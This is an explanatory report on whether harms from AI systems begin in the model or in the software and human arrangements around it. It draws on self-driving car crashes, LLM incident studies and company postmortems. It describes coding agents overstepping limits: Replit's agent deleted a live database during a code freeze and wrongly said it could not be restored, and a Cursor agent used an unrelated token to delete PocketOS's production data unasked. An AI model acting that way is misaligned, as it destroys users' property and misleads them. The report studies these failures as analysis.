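Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Because Volvo's braking did not depend on Uber's labels, the simulation comes close to testing what would have happened if only the integration had been corrected. It assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle,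 and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber fixed the incompatibility by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, Volvo's system stayed on.

### The person who was supposed to catch the error

Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. In interviews after the crash, she said she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system. But the tablet's records showed no interaction, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone for the whole trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked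 up about one second before it.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. Police drove the same car at the same time of night towards an officer standing near the traffic lanes in similar clothes, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

But attention is hard to maintain when there is rarely anything to do. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB calls this problem automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works. The research it cites found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Improving Uber's software could therefore have made its operators less effective as a safeguard.

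Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A second person could have noticed the pedestrian, or at least discouraged the operator from watching television. As a rough illustration, if two people each independently looked away 34% of the time, both would be looking away only about 12% of the time.

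Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, so it had evidence of the problem before the crash. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The company had no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

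Several of Uber's design decisions depended on the operator. The one-second pause gave the operator time to act. Without Volvo's braking, only the operator could brake hard once Uber's system could no longer avoid a collision. Removing the second operator left only one person watching. One distracted person was therefore enough to defeat all these arrangements, like the wrong body weight in the drug-dosing example.

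### What the NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross the road where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

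ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* instead presents the safety culture as the main cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which uses the crash to argue that accounts of AI safety neglect people and organisations, also gives the safety culture as the official cause. Both change the ranking of the causes, though they reflect the emphasis of the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt. According to ISHN, Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

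Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted the evidence that people monitor automation badly and still ranked the operator first. The operator did break a clear rule, and watching the road was her job. But a company that relies on someone to do a job people are known to do badly should expect lapses and prepare for them. On the narrow reading of failure, the integration was therefore faulty, whether or not the operator was also to blame.

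### A driver who hardly touched the wheel

Two years earlier, on 7 May 2016, a man died near Williston, Florida, while supervising his own car, a Tesla Model S. A truck turned left across the car's path, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph. The driver was using Autopilot, which combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the truck. The weather was clear, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

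It's doubtful that missing the truck was a model error. Tesla had designed the system to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, asked other companies about their systems, and none said it had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's collision-avoidance system had no defect.

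The NTSB looked at where and how people could use Autopilot, and how this compared with its operational design domain, the conditions under which it was designed to work properly. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps, where a truck would not normally turn across traffic. The road near Williston had ordinary intersections, but Autopilot worked there anyway. The software already used data on the type of road to set a maximum speed, which was 90 mph on the road where the crash happened. Tesla could have used such data to make Autopilot unavailable on unsuitable roads.

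The car also had a poor measure of the driver's attention. It used force on the steering wheel as a stand-in for attention, as cost was used for medical need, but a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The system checked for small turning forces and displayed a warning if it detected none for long enough. Touching the wheel was enough to restart the sequence. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the system detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds of that time. The longest period without detected hands was nearly six minutes. The system displayed seven warnings, six of which progressed to a chime.

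The NTSB gave the probable causes as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task". It recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

In September 2016, Tesla had already shortened the time before a warning. At speeds above 45 mph, the first warning came after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel. If the driver ignored three sequences of alerts, the car could disable automatic steering until the driver restarted it or an hour had passed. A United Nations regulation then about to take effect in Europe required a warning after 15 seconds. In 2019, another Tesla went under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. The NTSB again cited a truck driver's failure to yield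 and a car driver's overreliance on automation, but this time it also listed as a contributing factor Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate.

### A safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

When a car has no driver, its software must decide what to do after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

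The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop and staying where it was. The car began to move again 0.05 seconds after stopping, with the woman underneath.

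The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault mode that stopped the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The last error involved a mistake in the map. Cruise said the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane, which contributed to the decision to pull over.

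To classify the impact, the software relied on tracking the woman just before the collision. By then she was so close that the car's body partly hid her from its laser sensors. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

Pulling over was meant to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. After a light bump, moving out of traffic is sensible. Cruise also had reason to avoid blocking the road, because San Francisco officials had complained about its cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

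Whether pulling over is worth the risk depends on more than the most likely kind of collision. Let *p* be the probability that someone is trapped under the car, *H* the harm from dragging that person, and *B* the harm from blocking the lane when nobody is trapped. Ignoring other consequences, pulling over is better only if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only if *p* is below about 0.1%. If a classifier correctly identified side impacts 99% of the time and someone was under the car in the remaining 1%, it would not be accurate enough on its own to justify pulling over, but a car that acts only on the most likely label would pull over anyway.

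Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without at least an override from Cruise's remote assistance staff, because it had probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. Contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over by then. Requiring cars to wait for the staff would have prevented the dragging without improving the classifier, but it would also have left more cars stopped in the road after harmless bumps.

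The remote staff apparently understood almost immediately that the car had dragged someone, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. When Cruise's managers met regulators later that day, they didn't say that the car had dragged someone. They played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later. In November, Cruise filed a recall to update the software.

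The software also had opportunities to prevent the first contact. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. Braking as soon as she entered the Cruise car's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided her completely, but the car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered.

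Summaries of the investigation can make the software look better than this. Cruise says that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the same finding but leaves out that it applies only to the time before the Nissan hit her. In Koopman's timeline, the car lost track of her two seconds before hitting her, and afterwards identified her only intermittently.

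One of the software's correct predictions also led to questionable driving. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Speeding up left the car less time to respond if anything unexpected happened. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take care and slow down, or do whatever else is necessary.

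### What correcting the model would have left in place

The test of correcting one part at a time leads to a similar conclusion for the Tempe and San Francisco accidents, but a less certain one for the Williston accident.

| Harm | Correct only the model | Correct only the integration |
|---|---|---|
| The death in Tempe | Consistent recognition of a pedestrian crossing the road would probably have prevented it. | Volvo's braking or an attentive operator would probably have prevented it. |
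| The death near Williston | The car would have needed to detect crossing traffic, which Tesla had not designed it to do. | Blocking Autopilot on that road would have returned the driving to the driver, who might then have seen the truck. |
| The dragging in San Francisco | Recognising a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. | Waiting for remote staff would have kept the car still. |

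Where either correction would have worked, the answer depends on what the makers should have expected. In Tempe, Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its operator training covered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that because the system was still in development, Uber should have expected errors and put other safeguards in place to contain them. Similarly, Cruise could not assume that a car would always identify what it had hit, because the car's own body could hide a person from its sensors.

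Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, and Uber's system reported none in Tempe. Koopman describes the Cruise problem as one of "functional insufficiencies", a term from automotive safety standards for when a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation.

Blaming only the model would have led to an incomplete repair. Cruise could have trained its software to recognise that particular impact, but its cars would still have driven off a twentieth of a second after the next collision they misclassified. Even if Uber had trained its classifier on thousands of pictures of people pushing bicycles, the software would still have discarded the positions that showed where a person was going the next time the labels alternated, perhaps for someone in a wheelchair or a child pulling a cart.

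## How do systems built on language models fail?

The parts of a system built on a large language model mostly exchange text, whereas Uber's programs exchanged labels and predicted paths. The model learned from an enormous amount of writing to continue a text, one short fragment at a time. Other programs assemble the text it continues and act on what it writes. A mistake in the assembled text rarely stops the system, because the model will produce a fluent continuation of almost anything.

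### The parts and their joins

An online shop might use an assistant built on a language model to answer customers' questions and pay refunds. The shop's software first gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as the refund rules. A retrieval program searches the shop's documents for passages related to the customer's question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a program that looks up an order. Permissions limit what each tool may do. Orchestration code chooses what the model receives at each step, repeats steps that failed and stops when the task is done. The system is an agent if the model's output selects the next action at each step.

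| Join | What can go wrong | What the customer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and model | Two instructions conflict, or an outdated one is still there. | Replies switch between curt and long-winded. |
| Retrieval and model | The search returns irrelevant or outdated passages. | The assistant quotes last year's refund rules. |
| Model and tool | A request has the right format but the wrong content. | The refund is for a different order. |
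| Tool and permissions | The tool can do more than the task needs. | A request to cancel one order deletes the whole account. |
| Orchestration and the other parts | The code drops earlier text or repeats a step. | The assistant asks for the order number again, or pays twice. |
| Output and user | Nothing checks the reply. | The customer relies on a rule that doesn't exist. |

Air Canada's chatbot failed at the last of these joins. Bajaj (2026) recounts in *Evaluation Blindness* that it wrongly told a grieving passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. A tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable. Although the model made the error, Bajaj emphasises that no part of the system checked its reply against the airline's policies before the passenger read it.

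Engineers can easily look for a fault in the wrong part of a system built on a language model. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, draws on earlier research to describe fifteen kinds of failure, several of which lead to this mistake. If two standing instructions conflict, the output becomes unstable and engineers may conclude that the model is unreliable. They may also blame the model's reasoning when an outside tool has broken down. Conversely, when a model requests a function that doesn't exist, developers spend their time examining the tool rather than the model.

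### What 150 incident reports contain

For *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 reports of incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that agreed to share anonymised reports. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. Two researchers coded the reports independently and sorted them into 23 failure modes in five groups.

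| Group | Incidents | Most common failure mode, as a share of all 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 (25%) | The search index is out of date or no longer matches the queries (10.7%) |
| Generation | 31 (21%) | The model makes false statements after receiving irrelevant passages (8.0%) |
| Tools | 29 (19%) | One slow tool holds up the rest of the system (6.7%) |
| Orchestration | 28 (19%) | The system retries endlessly or gets stuck (6.0%) |
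| "Integration" | 24 (16%) | Data change type between two components (5.3%) |

Paul and Nandy use "integration" mainly for errors in the type, encoding or volume of data crossing a boundary. An outdated search index and an endless retry are also faults in how people connected the parts, so the 16% is not the share of integration failures on the narrow reading.

Some of these failures are easy to notice. In eight of the ten incidents with a slow tool, the whole system's throughput fell by 60% to 80% within minutes. In another incident, a tool returned malformed data and the orchestration code kept repeating the request over a weekend, which cost $2,400.

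In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while its outputs were wrong. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to discover these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The real gap may be wider, because incident reports leave out failures that nobody noticed.

### Nine days of wrong answers

One company's retrieval program stopped finding the right documents after a scheduled maintenance job. Such programs usually search by meaning instead of by exact words. An embedding model converts each document into a long list of numbers, and documents about similar things get similar lists. The search index stores these lists. When a user asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way and looks for the documents whose lists are closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a document *d* is their cosine similarity,

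cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

The maintenance job rebuilt the index with a newer embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, but the program that converted the questions still used the old model, text-embedding-ada-002. Each model works well by itself, but the numbers in their lists mean different things. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the old model represents refunds as (1, 0) and deliveries as (0, 1), while the new model does the reverse. A question about refunds becomes (1, 0). The refund document in the new index is (0, 1), so its similarity to the question is 0, while the delivery document scores a perfect 1.

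The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The drop caused no error message, because the two models produce lists of the same length and the program always returned a fixed number of documents, however poor the match. The language model wrote fluent answers from these irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained and someone investigated.

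The fix was to use the same embedding model for queries and documents. Retraining the language model wouldn't have solved the problem, because it was summarising what it received. If a wrong answer harmed someone, this was an integration failure on the narrow reading. One could object that the language model should have detected that the documents didn't answer the question. A more cautious model would have limited the damage, but users would have received refusals instead of answers.

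Bajaj's definition of a silent failure explains why the company's monitoring was no help. Let *s* be the state of a failing system and *M* the set of measurements that its operators have in place. Then

δ(*s*, *M*) = 1 if at least one measurement in *M* is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise

A failure is silent when δ = 0. The re-indexing fault gives δ = 0 when *M* contains only response times, error rates and uptime. Adding the average similarity to *M* would have given δ = 1 on the first day. Bajaj calls such a failure incidental, because nobody had installed an available measurement that would have revealed it. A failure is structural when no measurement of the system's available signals would have revealed it.

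Bajaj found that 53% of 36 incidents documented in court papers, regulatory filings and other public sources were silent, close to Paul and Nandy's 51%. Both figures describe incidents that someone chose to write up, so neither measures how common silent failures are in general.

### Breaking a system on purpose

Paul and Nandy also built a system to test remedies. It had six components: a question router, a document retriever, a program that reordered the retrieved documents, a language model, a program that ran four tools, and the orchestration code. They devised one deliberate fault for each of the 23 failure modes, such as silently swapping the embedding model or making a tool progressively slower. They ran each fault scenario 100 times with each remedy they were testing and 100 times without it.

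| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | After five failures in 30 seconds, the software stops waiting for a component and passes on a prepared fallback response. | A failure reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8. |
| Quality gate | A check between components tests, for example, whether the retrieved documents resemble the question. | It caught 73% of silent failures before they reached users. |
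| Isolation | Each component has its own share of memory and connections. | A failure affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78%. |
| Semantic validator | A check tests whether a correctly formatted value also makes sense. | It caught 81% of the errors that format checks missed. |
| Typed interface | Components check the type of all data that pass between them. | Failures in the "integration" group fell by 92%. |

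Systems with at least three of these remedies recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with basic monitoring alone. The quality gate required an average similarity of at least 0.62. A similar gate would probably have stopped the re-indexing fault, which lowered the average to 0.41, though the right threshold varies by system. Gates added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request, most of it spent checking the model's answer against the documents.

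These results come from a single small system, and the same researchers supplied both the faults and the remedies. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that a system with more than 20 components, or with people involved in its decisions, may fail in ways that theirs could not. They also acknowledge that many teams already wait longer before each successive retry, so the improvement over ordinary practice may be smaller than the improvement over monitoring alone. The 53 company reports came from a few organisations, and the open-source reports are skewed towards two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

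### What other catalogues of faults add

Paul and Nandy summarise *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (2025), in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 records of groups of language-model agents dividing up tasks. The study identified 14 failure modes, concerning system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of finished work. The main concern here is failure without an outright crash. Vinay describes, for example, how shared memory can disappear mid-task, leaving the agents to carry on from different versions of events. An engineer might notice only that the group finishes fewer tasks.

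Retrieval and tools fall largely outside that study. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines the connection to tools in detail. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for an application to offer tools and data to a language model. A program called a server provides the tools, and an application called the host uses them.

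Taraghi and colleagues found 13,555 software projects with such servers, kept 279 that met their criteria for popularity and content, and manually labelled 407 reports of bugs related to the protocol. About 32% of the labels concerned the configuration of the server and its tools, 29% the server and its host, and 27% the setting in which the server runs. The rest concerned documentation and ordinary programming mistakes. The researchers excluded faults in the models, so these figures can't be used to compare how often the model and the integration cause failures.

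The taxonomy classifies each fault by where someone could fix it. A missing software package can therefore fall into any of three categories, depending on whether it stops the server from starting, prevents one tool from loading, or is missing only from the environment in which the host launches the server. In a survey of people who build such servers, two thirds had encountered problems with handling a tool's response, making this the most widely encountered fault. In those cases, the model may have chosen the right tool and the tool may have run correctly, but the result didn't arrive in a usable form.

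Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIDL*, collected 146 defects in software that calls language models and found that error messages often point to the wrong place. One agent system started a web search when users asked what it could do. The developers had never written a prompt for describing the system's abilities, but the behavior suggested a fault in the code that chose which agent should answer. In another program, the error message pointed to the call to OpenAI's model. The defect was in the code that prepared the call, which included a field for tool results even when there were none.

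Tan and colleagues' program for finding such defects maps the links between code, prompts and configuration files. It then uses a language model to predict whether correcting a suspect file would make the symptoms disappear. This resembles the test of correcting one part at a time, except that no one runs the experiment. The program ranked the faulty file among its first three guesses about 19% more often than the existing tools it was compared with.

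### When the same model starts to behave differently

Companies that develop language models have also published accounts of failures in the software around the models. The table lists seven changes that made a chatbot or agent worse.

| Company and product | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok | A code update added outdated instructions. | 7–8 July 2025 |
| Anthropic, Claude | Software sent some requests to the wrong servers. | 5 August – 4 September 2025 |
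| Anthropic, Claude | A wrong setting corrupted the output. | 25 August – 2 September 2025 |
| Anthropic, Claude | New code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler. | Late August – 12 September 2025 |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | The default amount of reasoning went from high to medium. | 4 March – 7 April 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning. | 26 March – 10 April 2026 |
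| Anthropic, Claude Code | The system prompt limited the length of replies. | 16–20 April 2026 |

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code outside the language model had unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI tested removing parts of these instructions and identified three lines as the cause. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone of a post and keep the conversation engaging. The instruction to match a post's tone, which is harmless in a friendly conversation, led Grok to repeat the hatred in hateful posts.

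xAI's experiments suggest that correcting the instructions was enough to remove the behaviour, but they don't clear the model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written before xAI published its explanation, thought it likely that Grok's training had also played a role. A model with different training might have ignored the three lines. Czopek also reports that, only days earlier, xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so the outdated code was not the only source of such instructions.

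The incident then affected Grok through retrieval. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), its new model, Grok 4, had no surname and searched the internet when a user asked for one. The search found posts about "MechaHitler". The system's earlier output had become part of its input, which is a feedback loop of the kind Sculley and colleagues described.

Anthropic's failures in 2025 were less conspicuous. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing fault at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing also tended to send users back to the same server, so some people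 had a much worse experience than others.

The compiler bug shows how a system can spoil a correct prediction. For each fragment of text, Claude calculates the probability of every possible continuation, and separate code chooses among the most probable ones. Some of this code used 16-bit numbers and some used 32-bit numbers, so different parts could calculate different answers for which continuation was the most probable, and that continuation was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable continuations. Without the workaround, that method returned completely wrong results under some conditions.

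A company that paid for access to Claude would have seen only bad text and could reasonably have called it a model error. Anthropic's engineers could see that the model had calculated the probabilities and that the surrounding code had lost the best candidate. Whether someone calls this an integration failure therefore depends on where they draw the model's boundary.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the three faults, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The test results also varied too much by chance to reveal a small decline. The company's privacy rules restricted which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic learned of the problem mainly from users' complaints, which were hard to interpret because the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms.

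The Claude Code failures of 2026 come closer to a controlled experiment, because developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the failures to three changes in the software around the model, and Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame. The explanation is Anthropic's account of its own product, but a user, Stella Laurenzo, had also found evidence of a change. She analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026).

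The most instructive of the three changes affected how the model's reasoning was stored. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see at each step why it made earlier edits. To save money, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the software delete it again at every later step of that session. The agent went on editing files with less and less of its earlier reasoning available, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

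The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It did damage only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made the problem harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The harm from the length limit was equally hard to detect. The limit told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and weeks of internal testing showed no decline. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

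Anthropic chose the lower default for reasoning because it expected only slightly worse answers and much shorter waits. It later called this the wrong trade-off. The software worked as intended, unlike in the case of the deletion bug, but Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted. The harm in all three cases was mostly wasted time and money. On the wide reading, the three cases are failures only if such losses count as harm.

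### Two agents that deleted live data

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because its output takes effect without anyone reading it first. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of the software investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin the data could not be restored, and that he restored it by hand.

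Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible". According to The Stack, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These changes suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction to the agent, and that nothing in the software enforced it.

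The better-documented case is that of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), an agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives one account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on behalf of Railway, which hosted the database.

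The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found mismatched credentials. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a command that deleted the storage volume containing the live data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

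| Safeguard | What was in place | What Railway changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Cursor's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. | Nothing, since the rules were not Railway's. |
| Scope of the token | Narrower tokens existed, but this one gave access to the whole account. | It promised to make the choice clearer. |
| Delay | Deletions from the dashboard took effect after 48 hours, but deletions by a program were immediate. | All deletions now wait 48 hours. |
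| Backups | Deleting the volume also removed the customer's access to its backups. | It now delays the deletion of backups too. |

PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning rental businesses had no record of bookings for customers standing at the counter. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, apparently in full. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage.

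Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that some tokens work only for one workspace or one project, but admitted that the website didn't make clear which to choose. These restrictions mostly limit where a token works, whereas Crane also wanted to limit which operations it permits. A token confined to the staging environment would have protected the live data. But a token for managing the live system's domains might have needed access to the live environment, and in that case only a limit on operations would have helped.

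Crane also published the explanation the agent gave when asked, and called it a confession. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

Correcting either the model or the integration alone would have prevented the loss. An agent that stopped to ask about the credentials would have deleted nothing, and the 48-hour delay would have let Crane cancel the deletion. Railway already required that delay for deletions made through its dashboard, so the immediate deletion was a fault by its own standard. Even a rare mistake would justify such a delay. If an agent took a destructive step in one of every 10,000 tasks, a company that ran 200 tasks a day would expect one about every seven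 weeks.

### A harmful step from a harmless request

Fault is harder to assign when the agent needs the permission it misuses. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* studies agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. It counts behaviour as unintended only if the request is harmless, no attacker is involved, and the agent takes coordinated steps towards an unsafe result that the user didn't want. The user's wishes include those reasonably left unsaid. A result is unsafe if, for instance, it exposes private data, corrupts files or weakens the computer's security.

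In the main example, a user asks an agent to set up an account with limited rights on a computer that people log into remotely. The agent edits the file that controls remote logins. It should change the rules for the new account only, but it turns on password logins for every account, which makes the whole computer easier to break into.

The researchers started from 66 ordinary tasks in an existing test for such agents. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and reworded the request slightly to make that harm more likely, for example by making the request more ambiguous. Other models checked that the new request still sounded realistic and harmless. If the agent did no harm, the program used the record of the attempt to reword the request again, up to ten times. This produced results for 361 initial rewordings.

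For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the program found a request that led to harm for up to 72.5% of the rewordings in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. These results cover only tasks in which repeated runs of the original request had caused no harm. For Claude 4.5 Opus, a more capable model, the program succeeded with about 86% of a sample of 120 rewordings. Roughly one in ten of Haiku's rewordings led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical.

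Three researchers checked a sample of the cases the automatic judge had marked as harmful and confirmed 79.5% of them, so these rates are somewhat too high. Ordinary users would also not see these rates, because the program was searching for requests that go wrong, and 69% to 86% of its successes needed further rewording after the first attempt. Still, the weaknesses were not specific to one model. When the researchers gave 117 confirmed requests to seven other agents, each agent did harm on 35% to 54% of them in at least one of three runs.

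There is a strong case for blaming the model, because the user's request was reasonable, every tool worked as intended, and the harmful step came from the model's output. In these cases, agents often fail to preserve data, limit the scope of their changes or use the fewest privileges necessary unless told to. A vague request to clean up files, for example, can lead an agent to delete far too many. Stricter permissions are of limited use, because an agent with permission to edit the login file can still edit it incorrectly.

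The argument for blaming the integration starts with the study's own observation that no request in ordinary language can list every constraint, so anyone who connects a model to an administrator's account should expect some misunderstandings. The integrators could show the user each change to a security setting before it takes effect, save the old file so that the user can restore it, or provide a tool that can edit only one account's rules. But if the agent asks for approval at every step, users may approve by habit, much as nurses stop responding to frequent false alarms.

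Requiring coordinated steps also makes the model's share of the blame look clearer than it is. The researchers distinguish a planned step from a slip by reading the reasoning the agent writes down, which they acknowledge may not reflect how the model actually arrived at the action. Operator doesn't display its reasoning, so they had to judge it from its actions alone. An agent that misread one word in the request could leave the same record as one that disregarded a safety principle.

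The model's specification can settle some of these cases, as it did for the ward's warning score. If a developer offers a model for managing computers without supervision, then opening every account to password logins is a model error. If the developer instead warns that the model may change more than the user wanted and advises people to review its changes, then a company that lets it edit security settings without review has integrated it wrongly. The PocketOS case is easier to classify. Whatever the model's faults, its integrators had given it the power to delete a live database, and repairing a mismatched credential in a staging environment did not require that power.

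## How many failures begin outside the model?

The loss of PocketOS's database shows that a failure can depend on the software around a model, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Since 2023, several researchers have published counts of how many failures in a collection of cases began outside the model. The share ranges from about two fifths to all of them, depending on the cases and the rule for deciding where each failure began.

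### Six mechanisms of harm

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, contains more than 1,200 incidents in which AI or another algorithmic system caused harm or nearly did. Researchers at CSET examined more than 200 of them, tracing the chain of events between each system's deployment and the harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from recurring patterns in these chains.

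| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose. | Apps make fake nude images of real people. |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developers' intentions. | Forum users imitate celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings. |
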